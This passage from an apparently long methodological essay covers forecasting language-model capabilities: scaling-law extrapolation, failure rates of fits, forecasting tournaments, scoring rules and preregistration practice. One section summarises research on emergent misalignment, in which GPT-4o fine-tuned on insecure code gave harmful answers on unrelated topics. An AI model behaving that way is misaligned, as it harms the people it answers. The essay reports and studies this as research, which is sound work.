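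The researchers suggest that a forecast may be unreliable if the task's loss fluctuates a lot over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7-billion-parameter model. But most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, where the fluctuation and the error were both very large. Without Winogrande, the values in the paper give a correlation of about 0.33, so a steady loss is only weak evidence that a forecast is reliable.

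Bhagia and colleagues also tried other intermediate measures. The loss on general web text gave a smaller average error than the task loss, about 2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. They still recommend the task loss, partly because it did better on the two benchmarks with the most questions. That is a sensible reason, but they could compare the measures only because they knew the target models' scores. Someone making a real forecast has to choose a measure before knowing those scores.

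All these results take the option whose text has the lowest loss as the model's answer. When the prompt labels the options with letters and the model has to pick one, small models score at about chance level. In this lettered format, the two target models' accuracy rose abruptly on all the tasks at once, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The ladder could not predict this rise. The researchers did forecast the final MMLU scores in the lettered format to within half a point, but they fitted the second step of the prediction to the target models' own checkpoints from after the rise.

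### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski and colleagues, whose direct fit was accurate on ARC Challenge, skip the intermediate loss. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They then fit

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the rescaled accuracy. The formula has the same form as OpenAI's, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms. Its output is therefore a benchmark score.

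They fitted the law to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, a 2,000-fold range, and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible curve with six constants and a bend had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks, which is a good reason to fix the formula before seeing the larger model's scores.

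On the same data, two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. The paper doesn't explain why the 1.5 differs from the 2.0 in its results for each benchmark. The researchers say that the two-step fits often matched the small models better but still extrapolated worse, yet in their own averages the two-step fits were also worse on the small models.

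Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose to more than 30 points. The two results can be reconciled by looking at how much data each fit had and how far it had to extrapolate. The merged formula had seven constants and only 16 data points, one for each finished ladder model, because it could not use the intermediate checkpoints. On one benchmark, the fitted curve did not depend on model size. The direct law has two constants and was fitted to dozens of training runs, all with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. It also extrapolated less than 7 times beyond its data, compared with 80 or 200 times for the merged formula. A direct fit is a good choice for a researcher with many runs and a nearby target, but when there are only a handful of small models and the target is distant, the loss provides information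 that the scores alone do not.

Neither method helps when the small models all score at chance. Krajewski and colleagues say that the direct fit becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and they give no calibrated intervals.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Developers sometimes want to predict the final performance of a model that is still training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* tests such predictions on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. It fits curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicts accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. It compares three predictors: the amount of training so far, the loss on general web text, and a proxy computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to worked solutions.

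They chose a proxy for each benchmark without using the final score, by fitting each candidate to the earlier half of the available checkpoints and keeping the one that best predicted the later half. Over ten benchmarks, predictions from the chosen proxies had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 for predictions from the amount of training and 5.9 for predictions from the loss.

The proxy gave the best prediction on five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, its prediction was off by 0.3 points, while those from the amount of training and the loss were off by about 10. The paper calls the proxy "comparable" on the other five benchmarks, which is too generous for two of them. On OpenBookQA, the proxy's prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the one from the amount of training was almost exactly right. On ARC Easy,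 the proxy's was off by 4.9 points and the loss's by 0.1.

The curve only converts a proxy value into an accuracy, so a complete forecast must also predict the proxy's final value. The researchers tested that step separately on harder reasoning benchmarks, over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, and the average error was 3% of the range over which the proxy moved. Because the checkpoints all come from one model, the results apply to longer training and do not show that the same curves connect small models to large ones.

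### Finding a threshold before any model reaches it

The methods so far need a score that has already begun to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict the point where a score will rise above chance, using only models that still score at chance.

They measure scale by pretraining loss, L, and describe the score as a flat line with a bend:

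score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. The aim is to predict E.

The method relies on fine-tuning models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, so weaker models can already do it, and more examples move the bend further towards weak models. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, D, and fitted the way the bend moved:

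E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

They then followed this curve back to a very small D, equal to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast for models without fine-tuning. They checked this forecast with versions of the same model that have 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The researchers counted a forecast as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The forecasts succeeded on all four benchmarks. The researchers also withheld the later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first models past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the models the forecast was based on. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammar), and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

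These figures make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. They use the earliest forecast that succeeded, but on GSM8K a later forecast based on more data narrowly failed. The researchers also compared versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks and found that using the logarithm of D generally worked better than using D itself, so a fair test would apply the chosen version to new tasks.

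Snell and colleagues made one forecast whose outcome nobody knew. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would need about 325 billion parameters to rise above this level, with a 90% interval from roughly 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because no such model existed.

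This forecast also shows roughly how strict a tolerance of 0.1 nats is. The predicted threshold is 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, and reaching it would take a model 4.6 times as large. At that scale, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of more than two in model size and still count as a success. The tolerance is stricter for smaller models because their loss falls faster as they grow.

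A forecast of the threshold gives little information about scores beyond it. The researchers chose the bent line to locate where scores start to rise and did not try to predict later scores. To predict, for example, that accuracy will exceed 40% at 100 billion parameters, a researcher would need another method as well.

The table compares the five approaches. The errors are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the distances differ.

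| Study | What it predicts | Distance beyond the fitted models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean log pass rate on groups of problems | At least 1,000 times the compute | No figure published |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy, through task loss | About 80 and 200 times the compute | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average, 11 at worst |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy, directly from compute | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
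| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | Accuracy later in one training run | About 18 times the training | 2.4 points on average, 6.9 at worst |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which the score leaves chance level | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks |

### How often the fits fail

Most of these studies selected tasks on which a forecast had some chance of working. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study. They checked whether scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. Scores fit a line closely on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, they got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose in an abrupt S-shape.

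Lourie, Hu and Cho classified the shapes of curves, but did not fit the small models and measure the error on larger ones. Their result therefore does not prove that most such forecasts fail, although researchers sometimes cite it as proof. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* is one paper that does. Tasks with S-shaped curves were classified as irregular, yet Bhagia and colleagues use such curves to predict accuracy. A forecast could likewise get the average trend of a noisy task right. So 39% is the share of tasks that suit one simple formula, and the share that some method could predict may be higher. It may also be lower, since a curve that fits well over the observed range can still bend beyond it.

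Their other finding is that the same task can show different scaling trends in different groups' results, which is more worrying for anyone who borrows a scaling law from another paper. They compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell with scale in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, one group saw no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

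The text on which researchers measure loss can also matter. When researchers measured loss on the web collection C4, models trained on RedPajama, which contains web pages, books and code, seemed to improve sooner on a conversational reading test than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on program code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. A forecast that uses loss as its measure of scale should therefore name the text used to measure it.

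Predictions from small models can also be wrong because the models are poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. When they took the best of 4 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law for the loss. With 64 combinations, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

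Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would find such a combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. If all the models are tuned equally but too little, the small ones end up further from their best achievable loss. The fitted curve is then too steep, and the forecast of a large model's score will tend to be too high. A researcher could then mistake the large model's ordinary score for a failure to improve.

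### Registering a forecast

A rule should set the fitting range, because a researcher who drops models one at a time until the curve looks right can obtain almost any forecast. For multiple-choice tasks, the rule might require a score at least 5 points above chance, as Krajewski and colleagues do. For open problems, it might require at least ten passes. All models in the range should have the same training data, prompt, and ratio of tokens to parameters, and each should be tuned enough for its size.

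Such a rule tends to make the estimated rates at the bottom of the range too high, because a model close to the cutoff qualifies only if it has been lucky. In the worked example, estimating the smallest model's rate as 0.0002 instead of 0.0001 lowered the forecast at 64C from 32% to 26%. Using one batch of answers to decide which models and problems qualify, and a fresh batch to estimate the rates, avoids this bias.

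The researcher should then hold out the largest of the small models and predict its score from the others. Suppose a third model, trained with 16C, passes 8% of the time. The logistic curve predicted 50%, so the researcher can drop it. OpenAI's law predicted 10%, which is close. Refitting the law to all three models changes the forecast at 64C from 32% to 27%. The researcher has now chosen the method without using any result from the target.

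The held-out test should span as large a gap in compute as the real forecast. Here both gaps are a factor of four. If the target model had 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, success over a factor of four would be weak evidence. Success is also weak evidence if the researcher tried twenty formulas on one held-out model and kept the best, since one of them was likely to come close by luck.

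The held-out error also helps set the interval. At 16C, the negative logarithm of the pass rate was 2.53, about 10% higher than the predicted 2.30. If the researcher allows for twice that error at 64C, the interval for the pass rate runs from 21% to 34%. Doubling the error is a judgement, because a single error is not enough to justify a confidence level such as 95%.

With more past forecasts, the researcher can better estimate how large a new forecast's error might be. If the new forecast is no harder than n earlier ones, the chance that its error will exceed all of theirs is 1 in n + 1. The ladder's forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model were off by 0.6 to 10.4 points on eight benchmarks. For a ninth benchmark of the same kind, an interval of about 10 points on either side of the forecast would have roughly an 89% chance of containing the score. That interval is much wider than the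 average error of 3.8 points suggests.

Finally, researchers have to state in the plan what counts as a miss. The measured score also has some error, so a workable rule is to count the forecast as a miss if the 95% interval around the measured score lies entirely outside the registered interval. Suppose the target model attempts 1,000 independent problems and the registered interval is 21% to 34%. A score of 38% has an interval of about 35% to 41%, so the forecast has missed. A score of 36% has an interval of about 33% to 39%, which overlaps the registered interval, so the result is inconclusive.

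Only a score above the forecast can support a claim of emergence, and the researcher should state in the plan how large the gap must be. A score below the forecast counts against the forecasting method. The plan should also list the changes that would cancel the forecast, such as new training data for the target model. Otherwise the researcher can use any change to excuse a wrong forecast. OpenAI published no such rules for GPT-4, so readers cannot tell whether the shortfall on the easiest problems was a small error or a failed prediction.

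## Recording what people expect before the result is known

A memory of surprise is weak evidence that an ability was unpredictable, though people often rely on it. Once people know a result, they tend to overestimate how likely they would have judged it beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A researcher with a striking result also has a reason to exaggerate how unexpected it was. Researchers can guard against both errors by recording dated predictions before the result is known.

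Fitting a curve to smaller models' results tests one formula for predicting a larger model's performance. Human forecasters can also consider new training methods and anything else they know, so their recorded forecasts test the broader claim that informed people did not expect the ability.

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind made the predictions, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compares the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the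 result was 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of their forecasts. However, progress on recognising deliberately altered images was somewhat slower than they expected.

### Rules for settling a question

The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. It raised the record from about 7%, according to Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

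Besides an exact deadline, a question needs to specify the benchmark version, the tools a model may use, and whose measurement counts. After the 2023 deadline for MATH, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% by running code, and that the question on the forecasting site Metaculus did not exclude this. Another reader replied that a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, because a short script can solve some of the problems by trying 1,000 answers. Such a rule should be in the question itself, where every forecaster will see it.

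Benchmarks can also change while a question is open. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that the maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, changed most of its tasks during the forecast year. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows for this by stating that a clear successor of comparable difficulty will replace the original test.

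Loosely worded milestones are hard to settle. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a 20% chance that an AI system would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal or conference by the end of the year. According to her article *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), AI agents had answered more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but several readers doubted that the agents could write the papers. She called the outcome ambiguous, though she felt the mathematics itself had met the standard.

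The record should also show who had inside information, because a forecast from someone who already knows the score cannot show whether the score was predictable. One forecaster withdrew from an MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Another reader objected that inside information makes a prediction market more accurate, which is a good argument if the aim is an accurate forecast rather than a test of predictability.

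### Scoring probabilities and intervals

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Two common rules for a yes-or-no question are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If the event happens, the scores are (1 − p)² and −ln p, where p is the forecaster's probability for the event, and lower scores are better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from a 2022 tournament with what happened. Superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accuracy) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

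| Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| 50% (for comparison) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly, so it is useful for events that forecasters consider unlikely. But one event is weak evidence about who forecasts better. The two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons.

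When the forecast is a range, a proper rule has to reward narrow intervals and penalise misses. For an 80% interval from l to u, the interval score is

(u − l) + 10 × (distance from the interval to the result, if the result falls outside)

The table applies this to three invented forecasts for MATH in 2022.

| 80% interval | Score if the result is 15% | Score if the result is 50.3% |
|---|---|---|
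| 8% to 20% | 12 | 12 + 10 × 30.3 = 315 |
| 8% to 45% | 37 | 37 + 10 × 5.3 = 90 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 |

Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes ten points from the penalty for a miss if the result lies above the interval. This is worthwhile as long as the forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a result above the interval. The same holds at the lower end, so forecasters do best by reporting an 80% interval that leaves what they believe is a 10% chance on each side. For a 90% interval, the multiplier for a miss is 20 instead of 10.

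Forecasters must be free to give intervals as wide as they want. Hypermind limited the width on some questions in 2021. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without this limit there was about a 40% chance his interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

### A baseline beside the human forecasts

A baseline is a mechanical extrapolation of past scores, which the organiser records at the same time as the human forecasts. It shows how much of a prediction comes from the existing trend and how much from judgement. It can also be hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not clearly beat the trend.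 (Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.)

Cotra gave a baseline alongside one of her forecasts for 2026, which lets readers see how far she adjusted from it and why. She was forecasting the longest time horizon of any model. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. The longest was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently. By early March, she already thought 24 hours was too low.

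A forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score shows how a baseline can fail because of its inputs. In February 2023, a month before the model's release, an outside forecaster estimated GPT-4's training compute, converted it into a loss with a scaling law, and predicted the MMLU score from a straight line fitted to earlier models. The prediction was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. But a later estimate of the compute was about four times the forecaster's, so the miss does not show that the relation between loss and score failed to hold for GPT-4.

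The forecaster called the prediction fairly accurate because it was about 8% below the true score of 86.4%. A reader replied that it implied 20.6% wrong answers when the real figure was 13.6%, about 50% too many errors. Both calculations are correct, so the measure of error should be fixed beforehand. A single predicted score also doesn't show whether a seven-point gap was within the expected range. In July 2022, Steinhardt had registered a full probability distribution for the best MMLU score. The 86.4% result fell at the 66th percentile of that distribution, so it was ordinary by his forecast.

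### How newer forecasts turned out

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. On each question, about 130 to 150 of them also gave 80% intervals.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
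| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.)

Most of the shares are close to 80%, but they cover only five results, no matter how many people forecast each one. The respondents were also unusual in that nearly all expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040, so they may have been less easily surprised than most researchers.

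Forecasts for FrontierMath also depended on when people made them. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

Forecasters did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, where they had almost no trend to extend. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that the best model at first solved none of the hard problems. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

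The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That may well be right, but a reader commented that the test set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The experts were also predicting the best score by any model. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more.

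A more recent forecast looked too low before the survey had closed. In April 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, the testing organisation METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Answers from before and after that date should be reported separately, because the later forecasters could have seen the new figure.

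### Asking how surprising a result would be

A forecasting tournament can only cover results that someone has thought of. But researchers who find something strange can still ask other people to predict it before publishing it.

A 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that the team found the effect by accident while testing whether models could describe their own behaviour. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the team ran a small survey asking people who did not know the result to predict it. The respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study of the effect, describes the result as highly unexpected to the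 experts surveyed.

Asking people for predictions before they know the result limits hindsight bias because they cannot adjust their answers to fit it. But if researchers describe one bizarre outcome and ask how likely it is, people may guess that it happened. A better survey would mix the real result with several plausible invented ones, ask for a probability for each, and exclude anyone who had already heard about the finding. If people rate the real result no less likely than the invented ones, they may just consider every unusual result unlikely.

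The survey should also specify the size of the effect. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had preregistered, and 20% of the time on questions selected because they showed the effect well. Someone might expect a rate of 6% and still be surprised by 20%.

"Emergent" means something different here than in Wei and colleagues' definition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data. The word refers to unintended generalisation, which researchers can find without comparing small and large models. Scale may still matter, since Berti and colleagues report that the effect grows with model size. They also note that three of six studies found an abrupt onset, but during training rather than between models of different sizes.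 A survey of how surprising people find a result doesn't measure either pattern.

### What a missed forecast shows

A result can be surprising without being discontinuous. It may far exceed the forecast because the forecasters were unskilled, the trend sped up, a new training method appeared, or the ability really did jump.

The first check on the forecasters is to compare their predictions with a baseline, a simple extrapolation of the trend. If the extrapolation was about right and the forecasters were wrong, they failed to use information they had. The choice of baseline matters for the 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours in April. Doubling every seven months, close to the long-run trend that Cotra used, would bring it to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is what the experts predicted. Doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast therefore looks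 low only if the faster, more recent trend is the right baseline.

Steinhardt also considered whether poor forecasting explained the MATH miss. He had paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the width of its forecast. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. This makes carelessness by the Hypermind forecasters an unlikely explanation, although it does not show that the score jumped with scale.

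We need results from several later models to distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. For example, a baseline could predict the scores of the next four models in a series, and we could then compare those predictions with the actual scores.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| One jump, then the old trend | 30% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
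| Faster trend | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% |

At the third model, results are 15 points above the baseline under either a jump or a faster trend. With results from all four models, the gap stays at 15 points after a jump but keeps growing under a faster trend. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) interpreted recent time horizons as a faster trend. New models had continued the rapid growth seen since 2024, which was one reason two forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

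A new training method can produce either pattern. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so its score is not directly comparable to the earlier record of about 7%. To separate the effect of the method from that of scale, researchers would have to give smaller models in the same family the same extra training. If they all improved and their scores rose smoothly with size, the method would explain the surprise.

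It also helps to record the reasons for a forecast. When Steinhardt registered his MATH forecast for 2023, he listed the improvements he expected and estimated how much each would add. The score rose by 18 points, within the range he had predicted. When he checked his reasons against what had happened, he found he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. If a forecaster records only a number, nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was lucky or which assumption made a forecast wrong.

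## Writing and lodging the preregistration

A preregistration needs a dated forecast, and it must also specify the claim, the prompt, the metrics and the rules for awkward cases. Otherwise, the researcher could change any of these after seeing the results.

### A form in two parts

Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part form for predictive modelling. Researchers complete part A before they train any models. It covers the research question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. They complete part B after they have settled on a model but before they test it. In this part they record the method, settings, random seeds and computing budget, state whether they have already used the test data, and list secondary analyses and any changes to part A.

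Before part A, researchers may look at the data to find missing values or check ranges, but not to see how the inputs relate to the outcome. Between the two parts, they can learn whatever they like from the training data, as long as they don't touch the test data.

In an emergence study, the smaller models' scores serve as the training data and the larger model's scores as the test data. The researcher therefore completes part A before scoring any model in the family, and part B after using the smaller models' scores to make a forecast. Someone who registered only the forecast could have tried twenty prompts on the smaller models first without readers knowing.

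### A completed example

For the earlier claim about four-digit addition, suppose the developer has released the models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters but has only announced the one with 100 billion. A researcher who saw a jump in a different model family wants to know whether this family will show one too. Part A might look like this.

| Part A, before scoring any model | Answer |
|---|---|
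| Claim | Exact match is below 5% at every size up to 30 billion parameters and above 40% at 100 billion. A forecast from the smaller models falls at least 25 points short. |
| Results already seen | Published curves for other families. No addition scores from this family. |
| Curves searched | 40 in another family: four operations, five lengths, two prompts. This study tests one. |
| Scale axis | Number of parameters. All models have 20 training tokens per parameter, from the same text. |
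| Test items | 100,000 sums for each smaller model and 10,000 for the largest. Both numbers are random, from 1000 to 9999. Script and seed attached. |
| Prompt | 4821 + 3357 = 8178 and 2604 + 5918 = 8522, then the new sum. No written reasoning. One answer per sum, sampled from the model's own probabilities. |
| Target metric | Exact match |
| Proxies | Edit distance in digits, and log-likelihood of the correct answer. A model that writes random digits has an edit distance of about 4. |
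| Null curve | Either −ln(success rate) = cN^(−a) or a logistic curve in log N, fitted to models with at least ten correct answers. Keep the curve that better predicts the 30-billion model from the smaller ones, then refit it with that model included. |
| Ambiguous outputs | Remove commas and score the first number. An answer without a number is wrong. |

The researcher lodges part A, scores the four smaller models and completes part B.

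| Part B, before seeing any output from the largest model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100,000 | 0, 31, 700 and 4,800, from smallest to largest |
| Choice of curve | The power law predicted 4.2% for the 30-billion model and the logistic curve 10.9%. The score was 4.8%, so the power law stays. |
| Forecast at 100 billion | Exact match 16%, interval 13% to 19%. Edit distance 1.5 digits, interval 1.4 to 1.6. |
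| If the metrics disagree | Exact match decides the claim. If it jumps but edit distance stays within its interval, the paper will not claim a jump in digit accuracy. |
| Output already seen from the largest model | None. The developer has not released it. |
| Secondary analyses | Three other prompts, all reported. Two people sort 100 random wrong answers from each model into carrying errors, missing digits and other. |
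| Permitted changes | Corrections to the scoring script, applied to every model, with results before and after. Different training text, or a ratio outside 18 to 22 tokens per parameter, cancels the forecast. |
| Changes since part A | Maximum answer length set at 12 tokens, after the smallest model failed to stop. |

As in the earlier worked extrapolation, the interval allows for twice the error on the held-out model. The negative logarithm of that 30-billion-parameter model's success rate was 3.04, about 4.5% below the predicted 3.18. Doubling this error gives an interval of 13% to 19%. The form also needs to state what would be concluded from every possible score.

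| 95% interval around the largest model's score | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 41% | The result supports the claim |
| Entirely above 19%, but not entirely above 41% | The forecast was too low, but the gap is too small to count as emergence |
| Overlaps 13% to 19% | No evidence of emergence |
| Entirely below 13% | The forecasting method failed |

The 41% is the forecast plus the 25 points in the claim. With 10,000 sums, the measured score has a margin of error under one point, so few results would fall on a boundary.

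Numerical predictions like this are rare but feasible. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, predicted a transition point of 0.435, give or take 0.03, before the researchers ran the main experiment.

Researchers should choose the rule for scoring ambiguous outputs more carefully than they usually do, because it can affect whether accuracy appears to increase with model size. Suppose the smallest model writes a number for only 10% of the sums and gets half of those right, while the largest always writes a number and also gets half right. Accuracy rises from 5% to 50% if answers without a number count as wrong, but it is 50% for both models if the researcher drops those answers. The paper should therefore report the share of answers without a number at each model size, whichever rule the form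 specifies.

Some studies can't settle their claim, and the form should allow for that. If the 30-billion model in the example had scored 12%, the score would already have begun to rise and the planned test would make little sense. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered "premise not met" as a possible result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during pretraining, marks every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassifies an unscoreable one. Its researchers also trained models from three extra seeds and left the results unread so that they could test later predictions on them.

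The registration must be just as precise about which results the researchers have already seen. For one experiment in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), the researchers completed three training runs before they froze the plan and added ten afterwards. The registration identifies which runs came before the freeze and which came after, so readers can check whether the later results agree with the earlier ones.

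### Where to lodge the form

The simplest place to lodge a preregistration is a public registry. The Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted both date the document and let the researcher keep it private until the study is finished. AsPredicted has a short form with eight questions, while OSF also accepts longer documents. The researcher should attach the scoring script, since a verbal description of a scoring rule almost always leaves some cases undecided.

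A researcher who wants to keep the plan secret can publish its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can recover the text from it. When the researcher later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same. For *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, the researchers lodged hashes of their files with OSF at four milestones and kept the registrations private until the first version of the paper appeared.

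A hash proves when a file was written only if an outsider dates the hash. *What Does a Harness Repair?* gives the hash of its plan and the time of the freeze to the second, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the only record of that time is in their private repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* also relies on local records. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the completed forms in the project's code repository. This is convenient, but a repository's owner can alter its dates, so a copy or a hash of the forms should also go to an outside service.

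An outside timestamp can show that a plan preceded the results only if it is dated before them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps of the study, the entry appeared 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first is the researchers' own logs. The paper discloses this problem, which the researchers could have avoided by waiting for the entry before starting each step.

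A researcher can lodge several plans privately and later reveal only the one that came true, and a timestamp won't expose this. For example, ten forecasts that each cover a different tenth of the accuracy scale are certain to include a correct one. *Preregistering NLP Research* lists multiple preregistrations among the kinds of fraud that the system can't prevent. OpenAI's private forecasts for GPT-4 have the same weakness. A public list of every registration in a project, with the contents still hidden, would make the trick much harder.

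Plans also change for good reasons, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives a full history of one case. The researchers registered forecasts of GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour on OSF on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, after the release, they improved their simulation and registered new forecasts, but did not change the hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected an error in a baseline, which made the baseline stronger. Readers can judge each change because the history shows what the team knew at the time.

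### Registering before a closed model is released

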